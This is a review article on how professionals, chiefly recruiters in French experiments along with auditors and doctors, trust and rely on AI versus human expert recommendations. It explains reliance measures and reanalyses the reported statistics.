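# Trust in AI and human expert recommendations among professionals, and the role of personality

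## Trust, reliance and how studies of advice measure them

Research on AI advice studies how people respond to recommendations from AI systems and compares this with how they respond to recommendations from other people. The typical setting is professional work, such as a recruiter choosing between two applicants or a doctor deciding whether a shadow on a scan needs a biopsy. The professional receives a recommendation from a human expert or an AI system and can accept or reject it, but remains responsible for the decision.

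Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, use "AI" for everything from simple algorithms and decision support systems to chatbots, as long as the system only advises and a person decides. In older experiments, such as those from 2015, the "AI" is often a statistical formula. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers on how well people use AI advice. Seven of them simulated the AI instead of using a working system. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, so there is much less evidence about working professionals than the number of published experiments suggests.

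### The judge-advisor experiment and the label experiment

Psychologists had a standard way of studying advice between people before they turned to advice from machines. In a judge-advisor experiment, a design that goes back to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995, the participant plays the judge:

1. The judge looks at the case and gives a first answer.
2. The judge receives a recommendation from an advisor.
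3. The judge gives a final answer, which can be the first one again.

The change from the first answer to the final one serves as the measure of the advice's influence. (Some people would change their minds on a second look anyway, so this is an approximation.)

That design alone does not show whether the source mattered. If patients follow a doctor more often than a computer, they may be biased against computers, or they may expect the doctor to be right more often, which could be sensible. A label experiment avoids this problem by giving every participant the same recommendation but telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. If the groups then differ in their trust or their decisions, the difference is a source effect, meaning that the label caused it.

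*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports several experiments of this kind. In one, 202 people guessed the weight of a man in a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The advice was the average of 415 guesses from an earlier study. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully attribute the advice either to other people or to an algorithm. Participants who were told it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice, while those who were told it came from other people moved 30%. The man weighed 164 pounds, so moving closer to the advice generally made guesses more accurate.

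The human source in that experiment was a crowd of earlier participants, not a specialist, so the result may not apply to a recruiter who weighs an AI system against an experienced colleague. Logg and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, in which people imagined themselves as patients and followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's.

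### A short history

Researchers were comparing human and mechanical judgement before AI was a field. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared specialists' informal judgements with formulas based on the rates of past outcomes. The studies covered matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better. Later counts agree, including an analysis from 2000 of 136 predictions, cited in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025). Mechanical methods did better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of the predictions, specialists did clearly better in fewer than 6%, and the rest were close. Specialists in the 1950s disbelieved Meehl's finding, and for decades the belief that people dislike algorithms rested largely on such anecdotes. *Algorithm Aversion*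 (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this tendency and tested one cause of it. People who had seen a statistical model make forecasting errors became less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. Four years later, Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their label experiments and called it algorithm appreciation.

Recht also explains why Meehl's result is so robust. In Meehl's comparison, there were only a few possible outcomes, the specialist and the formula had the same data, and they were judged by their average score over many cases. Under these conditions, if the future resembles the past, a formula that fits past averages is close to the best possible predictor almost by definition. The result doesn't extend to open-ended questions, for which Meehl thought specialists indispensable.

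To allow comparison across studies, algorithm aversion is defined here as giving less weight to advice from an algorithm than to comparable advice from a person, and algorithm appreciation as giving it more. Experiments have found both, but under different conditions. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school. Most of them first went through 15 past applicants and got feedback on how their own forecasts, the model's forecasts or both had turned out, while a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten further applicants. Participants were therefore comparing the model with their own judgement, and the aversion appeared after they had seen the model make mistakes. Logg and colleagues, who found appreciation, showed no mistakes and compared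 the algorithm with other people.

They also point out that in the control groups of the 2015 study, where participants had no record of performance to go on, people chose the model more often than the human. Later writers nevertheless cite that paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. The assumption runs deep in the field. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict how participants in a matchmaking experiment had used advice, and the researchers on average expected more weight on the human advice. The participants had in fact put more weight on the algorithm's. (Whether this holds for experts is another matter: national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did.)

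### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

"Trust" has two standard definitions in this research. Mayer and colleagues, writing about organisations in 1995, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Lee and See, writing about automation in 2004, defined it as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both definitions treat trust as a state of mind and require something to be at risk. However, a doctor may expect a system to be helpful but be unwilling to depend on it when a life is at stake, and so trust it by Lee and See's definition but not by Mayer and colleagues'.

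Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, also report an objection from philosophers that a person can rely on an AI system, much as on a chair, but cannot trust it, because real trust needs a partner with motives such as good will. This may be right about the concept, but people do answer questions about how far they trust AI systems, and the experiments record those answers.

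In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness, which depends on features such as its accuracy and fairness, from the trustworthiness a person perceives in it. People form that perception from cues, such as personal experience with the system or a certificate, and users who go by different cues can reach different views of the same product. They can also underestimate a reliable system or overestimate an unreliable one.

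Stated trust is how trustworthy a person says a recommendation or its source is, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a recommendation changes what the person decides. Because recommendations can be wrong, researchers also speak of appropriate reliance, which means following recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as a common definition but adds that the literature has not defined the term well. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice.

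Automation bias is a narrower term than over-reliance and means following a wrong automated recommendation when the available information contradicts it. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, connect the term with early studies of computer decision aids, whose users tended to accept advice even when it was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. A person who follows a wrong recommendation makes a mistake, but it is not automation bias if nothing in the available information could have exposed the error.

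An invented case tests these distinctions. A doctor in a crowded emergency department has a system that checks X-rays for fractures. She does not trust it and would rate it two out of seven on a questionnaire. For one patient, its output is "no fracture". Reading the image carefully would take her ten minutes and a dozen people are waiting, so she sends the patient home.

Her stated trust is low, but she has let the system settle the decision. She meets part of Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, because she has made herself vulnerable to the system's errors. But the definition also requires her to expect that the system will do its job, and the queue is why she followed it. Schlicker and colleagues warn that time pressure can produce behaviour that looks like trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give a similar example of a client who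 does not trust a bank advisor but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several studies to support the claim that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system.

Whether her reliance was appropriate depends on the state of the bone. If it was intact, she followed correct advice. If it had a break that was plain on the image, her reliance was automation bias, and more distrust would not have prevented it, since she already distrusted the system a good deal. The judgement can also change if we consider a whole year of patients instead of one. Schemmer and colleagues observe that if a system's errors are random, so that nobody could spot them, the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the human or the system. A doctor who never looks at the images could then be acting sensibly, whatever her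 opinion of the system, provided that its actual trustworthiness is high.

### Ratings of trust

Stated trust is the easiest of these to measure. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to respond to four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI". Everett and colleagues note that many such scales mix questions about trust with questions about the system's capabilities, such as its reliability. A high score can therefore mean that the person would let the system decide, or only that they believe it is accurate.

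Respondents may also give socially desirable ratings. A doctor who feels that good doctors ought to prefer a specialist to a machine may rate the specialist higher, regardless of whose advice she follows at work. In a hospital that has just bought an AI system, doctors may instead feel pressure to rate the AI higher. It is hard to know how large this distortion is. It is probably smaller for decisions that affect someone's pay or a patient, because choosing what looks good could then lose money or harm the patient.

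Self-reported ratings predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in what people did. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones, but changed their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. The mismatch has been more marked among recruiters, who said they trusted the human expert more but were still willing to follow an algorithm's incorrect recommendations.

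### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, studies usually measure reliance by weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two.

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an auditor first estimates that a company will lose $100,000 on unpaid bills, receives advice that the loss will be $160,000, and settles on $115,000. In thousands of dollars, the weight of advice is (115 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 15 / 60 = 0.25. A value of 0 means the auditor ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means they adopted it completely.

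According to Logg and colleagues' summary of research on human advice, someone who receives an estimate from one randomly chosen person should generally average it with their own, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice, and lose accuracy as a result. Participants who "appreciated" the algorithm discounted its advice less, giving it a weight of 0.45, but they still discounted it even though it came from an average of hundreds of guesses.

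The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. It goes above 1 if a person overshoots the advice and below 0 if they move away from it; Logg and colleagues reset such values to 1 and 0 respectively. The same average can also result from very different behaviour. For example, a mean of 0.25 across 100 auditors could occur because every one of them moved a quarter of the way to the advice, or because 25 adopted it completely and 75 ignored it.

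More importantly, the formula does not include the true value. The auditor's weight of advice in the example is 0.25 whether the company eventually loses 160, which would mean the auditor moved too little toward the advice, or 90, which would mean the auditor should not have moved at all. In the photograph experiment, more weight meant more accuracy only because the advice was nearly perfect.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

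Many professional decisions are yes-or-no. For these, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that account for whether the advice was right. Both use only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice.

Relative AI reliance = (cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer) / (all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases in which the person kept the right first answer) / (all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong)

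Take another invented doctor, who judges 100 X-rays as "fracture" or "no fracture", sees the AI's answer each time, and then decides.

| First judgement | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All cases | | 100 | 79 | 21 |

Relative AI reliance is 12 / 20 = 0.60. Relative self-reliance is 7 / 10 = 0.70.

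Simply counting how often the doctor agrees with the AI would overstate the advice's influence. The final answers match the advice in 85 of 100 cases (60 + 12 + 3 + 10), but 70 of the first answers matched it before the doctor had seen any advice, so the advice changed 15 decisions. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement. It also calculates a switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer, which is 15 / 30 = 0.50 for this doctor. The switch fraction measures influence, but it does not distinguish the 12 corrections from the 3 new mistakes.

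The over-reliance rate depends heavily on whether a study uses the first judgement. The AI was wrong 20 times, and the doctor's final answer matched the wrong advice 13 times, so counting all final answers gives a rate of 65%. In 10 of those 13 cases, however, the doctor had already made the same error alone. Schemmer and colleagues argue that these cases differ ethically from the others, because a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis on the AI's advice is not in the same position as one who would have missed it anyway. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 papers counted all final answers and another 10 used measures based on first judgements, so over-reliance rates from different studies may not be comparable.

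A person can do well on both scores and still be right less often than the AI alone. The doctor was right 70 times alone and 79 times with advice, but would have been right 80 times by copying the AI every time. The doctor therefore does not meet Schemmer and colleagues' demanding standard for appropriate reliance, which requires the person with the AI to do better than either would alone.

The two scores also need to be read together. Someone who ignores the content of the advice and switches at random in 30% of disagreements will score about 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.70 on relative self-reliance. The two scores add up to 1 for any rate of random switching, so only a sum above 1 is a sign that people can tell right advice from wrong.

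Schemmer and colleagues introduced these measures in an experiment in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time by design. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. These sum to 1.02, barely above what random switching would produce. The researchers took the self-reliance score as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but a simpler reading is that participants were reluctant to change their minds. With explanations (highlighted words in the review), the scores were 0.39 and 0.69, which looks like a modest gain in discernment. The average trust rating hardly differed, at 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the change.

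*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it is useful to separate cases where the advice is right from cases where it is wrong. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a reliable difference. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The overall rate rises whenever people follow more advice from a system that is usually right.

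### Studies without a first judgement

All of these calculations need a first judgement, but some experiments do not collect one. Participants see the case and the recommendation together and decide once. Four of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design, some of them alongside the two-step version. The design resembles many workplaces, where the AI's score is already on the screen when the professional opens the file. It also avoids asking for a first answer, which may alter the final decision because a person who has just committed to an answer may want to defend it.

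The drawback is that nobody can tell whether the recommendation changed the choice of a particular recruiter who agreed with it, so the researcher has to infer influence by comparing groups. Suppose 200 recruiters choose between applicants A and B, and half are randomly assigned to receive advice. Of the 100 without advice, 50 choose A, compared with 65 of the 100 who see a recommendation for A. Setting aside sampling error, the recommendation apparently produced a net gain of 15 choices for A. It may have moved 15 recruiters towards A, or it may have moved 20 towards A while 5 reacted against it and chose B.

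A study that compares only two source labels can measure the difference between their effects, but not how much either recommendation influenced people. If 65 of 100 recruiters choose candidate A on an algorithm's recommendation and 65 of 100 do so on an expert's, the source effect on their choices is zero. Both recommendations may still have had a large influence or none, and researchers would need a group that received no advice to find out which.

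## Recruiters who trusted the expert more but followed the algorithm's errors

Two experiments in France provide most of the evidence that recruiters' choices can diverge from their stated trust. *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) reports the first, in which 694 professionals who screen job applications chose between two applicants. The researchers did not record participants' judgements before showing them advice, but they included a group that received no advice.

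### The first experiment

The researchers wrote two short CVs for a human resources manager job, modelled on real ones from job sites. They varied the work experience, education, languages and managerial skills, so that one applicant matched the job description exactly and the other was less suitable. Four specialists in personnel management checked that the material was realistic.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of five groups. A control group saw only the job description and the CVs. The other four also saw a recommendation from either a human expert or an algorithm. The recommendation favoured either the suitable applicant (right advice) or the less suitable one (wrong advice).

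The human expert was the head of a recruitment agency that the hiring company had used several times before. Participants read excerpts from phone conversations in which this person gave an opinion. Both the algorithm and its maker, a start-up called "HR Predict", were fictional. The researchers described the start-up as using the latest machine learning and the algorithm as ranking applicants by how closely they matched the job description.

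This is close to a label experiment, but the two sources differed in more than their label. The expert had a history with the company and gave an opinion in conversation, while the algorithm came from an unknown firm and produced a match rate. Any source effect could come from one of these differences rather than a general attitude toward machines.

The participants came from a French online panel, and about half had at least three years of recruitment experience. Only 5% regularly used a system that recommends applicants, and 63% had never used one. These figures probably don't describe recruiters in 2026 well. The researchers used the first batch of participants as a pilot study and kept them in the final sample after checking that the recommendations affected them. This biases the combined results slightly towards finding an effect.

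Participants rated the trustworthiness of the recommendation on a 9-point scale. They also scored each CV on a 10-point scale and said which applicant they would rank first. The researchers subtracted the less suitable CV's score from the more suitable one's, so a positive gap means the recruiter preferred the right applicant. The questionnaire also covered personality, self-confidence, expertise and propensity to trust such systems. This propensity was by far the strongest predictor of trust in the algorithm's advice.

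### Stated trust

Recruiters who heard from the expert rated the recommendation 0.437 points higher on average than those who heard from the algorithm. The difference was statistically reliable but modest, about a third of a standard deviation. It was almost as large, at 0.396 points, when both sources were wrong.

The regression results imply average trust ratings of about 7.1 for the expert's right advice and 6.9 for the expert's wrong advice, compared with 6.6 and 6.5 for the algorithm's. All four are well above the middle of the scale, so the recruiters reported fair trust in the algorithm and somewhat more in the expert. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux overstate this result in their undated slides, *Comment l’intelligence artificielle transforme les pratiques de recrutement ?*, when they write that recruiters say they do not trust algorithms.

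The ratings also barely depended on whether the advice was right. Wrong advice from the algorithm lowered its rating by only 0.13 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either most recruiters did not notice that the recommendation favoured the weaker applicant, or they did not hold it against the source.

### The choices

The table shows the choices in all five groups. The group sizes and the percentages for correct advice are calculated from the totals and percentages in the 2022 paper.

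| Advice | Recruiters | Ranked the suitable CV first | Ranked the less suitable CV first | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 137 | 64.2% | 35.8% | 0.54 |
| Algorithm right | 139 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 0.63 |
| Algorithm wrong | 148 | 44.6% | 55.4% | −0.20 |
| Expert right | 135 | 74.1% | 25.9% | 0.76 |
| Expert wrong | 135 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.32 |

Most recruiters who received wrong advice from the algorithm ranked the less suitable applicant first, and theirs was the only group that gave that applicant the higher average score. Wrong advice from the expert influenced recruiters much less, and that group's result does not differ reliably from the control group's. Recruiters who received correct advice from either source did not do significantly better than those who received none.

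Of the 148 recruiters who received the wrong recommendation from the algorithm, 82 (55.4%) chose the less suitable applicant. About 53 of the 148 would probably have done so without any advice, judging by the control group, where 35.8% did. The wrong recommendation therefore changed the outcome for a net 29 recruiters, or about one in five.

*Believing or Not in Algorithms... ?*, an October 2022 conference version by Lacroux and Martin Lacroux, reports the same pattern and gives the number of participants as 1,100. Since the design and findings are the same, it is best treated as another account of this experiment, not as a replication.

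### Did the algorithm's errors do more harm?

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux had predicted that recruiters would follow the human expert more than the algorithm, even when the expert was wrong. They concluded instead that the algorithm had more influence, but the relevant comparisons in their data give mixed results.

The most direct comparison, between the two groups that received wrong advice, shows that recruiters made worse choices when the advice came from the algorithm. In that group, 55.4% of recruiters ranked the less suitable applicant first, compared with 40.0% of those who received the expert's wrong advice. A difference of 15.4 points between groups of this size would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. The scores differed in the same direction, by about half a point.

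The errors alone don't show whether recruiters relied more on the algorithm than on the expert, because reliance includes following right advice as well as wrong advice. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux first compared each source's average effect across both kinds of advice. Relative to the control group, the algorithm reduced the score gap by 0.34 points, while the expert left it unchanged. But this average is a poor measure of influence. Even if recruiters had copied every recommendation, the increases in the gap from right advice could have offset the decreases from wrong advice, leaving an average near zero.

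A better measure of each source's influence is how much the score gap changed between its right and wrong advice. The gap fell by 0.83 points when the algorithm's advice went from right to wrong, and by 0.44 when the expert's did. The difference between these two drops (the interaction) was 0.38, with a standard error of 0.234. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.84, so the data are compatible with a much larger influence for the algorithm and also with no difference.

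The rankings give a similar result. The share choosing the suitable applicant changed by 23.8 percentage points for the algorithm and 14.1 for the expert, a difference of 9.7 points with an interval from about −6 to 25.

When the advice was right, recruiters with the algorithm's advice did nearly 6 points worse than those with the expert's, a difference well within chance. Only about 10 points of the 15.4-point difference after wrong advice are therefore specific to errors. The algorithm's wrong advice had a significant effect and the expert's did not, but this doesn't show that the two effects differ. One result can fall just inside the threshold for significance and another just outside it with little difference between them.

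### The second experiment, with both sources at once

No recruiter in the first experiment saw both sources or had to choose between them, so the finding that recruiters trusted the expert more but followed the algorithm describes group averages. The second experiment gave a new sample of 746 professionals advice from an algorithm and a human expert at the same time. The slides for *Recruiters' Behaviors Faced with Dual (AI and human) Recommendations in Personnel Selection* (Lacroux and Martin Lacroux, 2023), presented at a management conference, give the results by group.

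| Advice | Chose the better CV | Trust in the algorithm | Trust in the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | | |
| Both right | 79.9% | 6.85 | 7.21 |
| Both wrong | 48.3% | 6.50 | 6.93 |
| Algorithm right, expert wrong | 59.7% | 6.58 | 7.30 |
| Algorithm wrong, expert right | 50.0% | 6.44 | 7.14 |

The expert and the algorithm had a large influence on recruiters' choices when they agreed. The share of recruiters choosing the better applicant was 15 percentage points higher than in the control group when both were right and 16 points lower when both were wrong. Recruiters in every group again trusted the expert more than the algorithm. The expert's highest trust rating, 7.30, came from the group where the expert was wrong and the algorithm was right, so recruiters' trust did not reflect which source was correct.

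The last two rows test which source recruiters followed. If they had given both sources equal weight, they should have chosen the better applicant equally often whichever source was right. They chose the better applicant 59.7% of the time when the algorithm was right and 50.0% when the expert was, a difference of 9.7 points.

The reliability of this difference depends on the group sizes, which the slides do not give. If the 746 people were split equally among the five groups, with about 149 in each, the standard error of the difference is about 5.8 points and the p-value is 0.09, so a difference at least this large would arise about one time in eleven if the sources had equal influence. The 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 21 points. A difference of this size would reach the usual 0.05 threshold with around 200 people in each of the two groups.

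Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux emphasise a different comparison. When the sources disagreed, only the algorithm's errors made choices significantly worse than having no advice. With equal groups this is correct, since the 50.0% who chose correctly when the algorithm was wrong is reliably below the control group's 64.6%, and the 59.7% when the expert was wrong is not. But this is the same weak inference as before, from one significant result and one non-significant one. They also conclude that recruiters follow a wrong algorithm more than a correct expert, but in the group that faced this choice, half followed each.

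The algorithm's advice moved people 9.7 points more than the expert's in this experiment and, by coincidence, also 9.7 points more in the first experiment's rankings. The two figures measure nearly the same quantity, so they can be pooled. Assuming that the influences of two simultaneous advisors add up, the pooled difference is about 10 points, with an interval from roughly half a point to 19. This is weak evidence that recruiters in these studies followed the algorithm more than the expert, since it depends on the assumed group sizes and comes from one research team.

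*Un humain et une IA pour (mieux) présélectionner les candidats ?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2026) appears to be the published version. It reports two experiments on recruiters who receive human and algorithmic advice. The 2023 abstract stated that recruiters comply more with the algorithm than with the human. The 2026 abstract is more cautiously worded and describes a paradox between recruiters' low stated trust in AI and its "differentiated effects" on their decisions.

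### Possible explanations

Automation bias could explain why recruiters followed the algorithm's errors, but the study doesn't establish that it did. The CVs contained the information participants needed to reject the wrong advice, as the definition of automation bias requires. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux compare their result with a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, in which people judging a criminal case often accepted incorrect advice from a computer system and did worse than people without advice. However, they decline to conclude that automation bias caused the choices, because so many recruiters picked the less suitable applicant without advice. A general habit of accepting automated output should also have helped when the output was right. Yet the algorithm's correct advice increased correct choices by only 4 points, even though there was plenty of room for improvement, with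 over a third of the control group choosing wrongly.

Recruiters may instead have believed that the algorithm had detected something they had missed. This would be a fairly sensible reason to follow it, since a competent source's preference is some evidence when two applicants look close. It would also explain why wrong advice did so little damage to trust. But recruiters could equally have supposed that the head of a recruitment agency had seen something they had missed, and they rated that person as more trustworthy. The explanation works only if they thought the algorithm was better at matching a CV to a job description and trusted the expert for broader reasons, which is possible. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that recruiters who had never used such systems did not know how opaque the systems can be. Asking participants why they followed the advice would have helped to settle this.

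In their slides, the researchers also suggest that recruiters may have given socially desirable answers, since AI in recruitment is a sensitive subject. This could explain the trust ratings but not the choices. The bias should also have been stronger in the second experiment, where participants rated both sources and could easily see which answer looked better. The expert's average lead in trust there was 0.55 points, not much more than the 0.44 in the first experiment, so seeing both sources did not appear to increase any such bias much.

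Trust ratings can also depend on what people know about a system's record, and participants knew nothing about HR Predict's. *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters* (Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 1,382 people, in which participants learned how a hiring algorithm's results compared with those of human recruiters. When they learned that the algorithm led to more women or members of racial minorities being hired, they rated it as more trustworthy and were more willing to follow its recommendations. When they learned that it led to fewer, they rated it as less trustworthy and were less willing to follow them. A low rating for an unknown start-up's product may therefore reflect a lack of information more than a settled view of AI.

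The simplest explanation is that the task had no clear right answer. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux wanted both applications to be believable and concede that they "did not differ appreciably". Without any prompting, 36% of professionals chose the "wrong" applicant, so the choice was close, and a small nudge is often enough to settle a close choice. A recruiter can without contradiction think a source fairly trustworthy, say 6.5 out of 9, and let it settle a decision that could have gone either way.

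This doesn't explain why the algorithm's advice influenced recruiters more than the expert's did, but that difference is the least certain part of the results. This does make the findings harder to apply when one applicant is plainly unqualified, because recruiters might then reject wrong advice whatever its source.

The slides suggest a different explanation, a kind of cognitive laziness, for the cases where the sources disagreed. Faced with contradictory advice, recruiters may have stopped comparing the CVs and picked a side. Someone who picks at random will choose the better applicant half the time. Across the two groups with conflicting advice, recruiters chose the better applicant about 55% of the time, compared with 65% in the control group. This is consistent with cognitive laziness, although the researchers did not measure effort.

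Recruiters may also be unaware of how much a system affects them. In *Resume-ing Control*, an interview study from April 2026, 22 recruiting professionals believed they kept final authority over their decisions, while generative AI shaped the information they used to make them. Although the study did not measure how much their decisions changed, it suggests that recruiters may give sincere but incorrect answers when asked about AI's influence.

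### Other experiments with recruiters

Recruiters favoured the human in an earlier study that measured their choices rather than their ratings. *Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm* (Oberst, De Quintana and colleagues, 2021) asked 135 recruitment professionals to make 20 choices about whom to hire as a pharmacologist. It used a conjoint design, in which applicants' attributes vary from one choice to the next and researchers infer from the choices how much weight each attribute carries. The attributes included a hiring algorithm's score and a human co-worker's recommendation. Participants were willing to accept a lower score from the algorithm if the co-worker's recommendation was at its maximum.

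This result suggests that recruiters do not always follow algorithms more than people. Differences between the studies might explain why the results differ. The human recommendation in the conjoint study came from a co-worker, a closer source than the head of an outside agency in the French experiments. Participants in the conjoint study could also weigh the two recommendations against each other, which may have brought their choices closer to their stated preferences. In the French experiments, participants read two CVs, and the advice may have affected how they read them. Oberst and colleagues also note that their participants' choices were fictitious and had no real consequences, a limitation that applies to the French experiments as well.

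*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which professionals chose between job applicants. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from human resources and half from banking. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each recruiter chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how many sums one of the chosen applicants had got right.

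A third of the participants decided alone. The others received recommendations from one of two versions of a working AI system trained on the applicants' results. The "generic" version, which strongly favoured men, used gender and nationality in its predictions, while the "fair" version used neither. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two versions equally often. The fair version reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias.

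The experiment had no human advisor, so it cannot show whether recruiters respond differently to human and algorithmic advice. It does show that professionals with money at stake kept following advice after an explicit warning about its flaw. Their reasons may have been financial, because discriminatory advice can still be accurate. Recruiters were paid for picking good performers, and in the researchers' checks the generic hiring model was right in 91% of cases, compared with 85% for the fair one. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

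Reliance was higher still in a University of Washington laboratory experiment in which people chose among applicants using simulated AI recommendations. According to the university's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose without recommendations, but when the recommendations were severely biased, their choices matched the AI's about 90% of the time. The CVs were AI-generated, which let the researchers control the applicants' qualifications but made the task less like real screening.

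People may follow wrong advice partly because the system is usually right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice of different quality and found that they were more likely to leave the work to the system when the quality was very high. More experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI and did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. If so, how much people rely on a system depends partly on how much effort they choose to spend. This explanation would apply poorly to HR Predict, which made a single recommendation and had no record of being right, but it may matter a good deal in an office where a system has performed well for months.

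Recruiters' low expectations of AI can also be mistaken. In a field experiment for *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview, together with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The AI-led interviews led to 12% more job offers than the human-led ones. According to Chicago Booth, about 60% of the professional recruiters surveyed had expected the AI-led interviews to be of lower quality, and about a third had expected them to lead to fewer offers.

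The AI in that study gathered information but did not recommend anyone, so the extra offers do not measure reliance on AI advice. But they show a similar gap between what recruiters say about AI and what happens when they use it, this time with real jobs and a current system. *Better Together* (2025) suggests that the information was worth using. In two field experiments, finalists selected with the help of AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists selected from CVs. The gain in predictive accuracy was largest for junior applicants, whose CVs contain the least information.

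Older evidence from real hiring concerns the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service-sector firms that used a job test to screen applicants. Managers could overrule the test's results, and those who appeared to do so more often made worse hires on average. The managers were not randomly assigned to make exceptions, and a job test is far simpler than a modern AI system, so the study doesn't show that recruiters should always defer to an algorithm. The researchers deliberately made some of HR Predict's advice wrong, but recruiters in an actual hiring office have to judge for themselves how often a system's advice is wrong.

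## Evidence from auditors, doctors, investors and security analysts

Recruiters in the French experiments said they trusted the human expert more, yet they followed the algorithm at least as readily. In other professions, too, reliance on AI can be higher or lower than stated trust suggests. In one experiment, auditors rated an AI system and a human specialist as about equally credible but gave the AI's evidence less weight. In another, radiologists rated advice lower when it had an AI label but followed it about as often as advice from a colleague.

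### Auditors and contradictory evidence

An auditor checks the accounts a company's managers prepare. Some of the figures are estimates, such as the amount a bank sets aside for loans it expects borrowers not to repay. If the bank sets aside too little, its profit looks too high, and the auditor can propose an adjustment. Auditors often lack the expertise to judge such estimates alone, so they ask a valuation specialist in their own firm for a second estimate. Some audit firms are building AI systems to do the specialist's job.

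In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested how auditors respond when a second estimate contradicts the managers' figure. Auditors proposed smaller adjustments to that figure when the second estimate came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist, particularly when the managers had used relatively objective inputs.

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the design and numbers in detail. The 170 participants were audit seniors at the four largest accounting firms and had four years' experience on average. Only 4% had worked with AI on an audit. They played the auditor in charge of a fictional bank's audit, and their firm's evidence suggested that the bank's managers had set aside $28 million too little.

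The disagreement was about the value of the property that secured the loans. The audit firm had used three indices of property prices, while the managers had used only the two most aggressive ones. This hinted that the managers' estimate might be biased.

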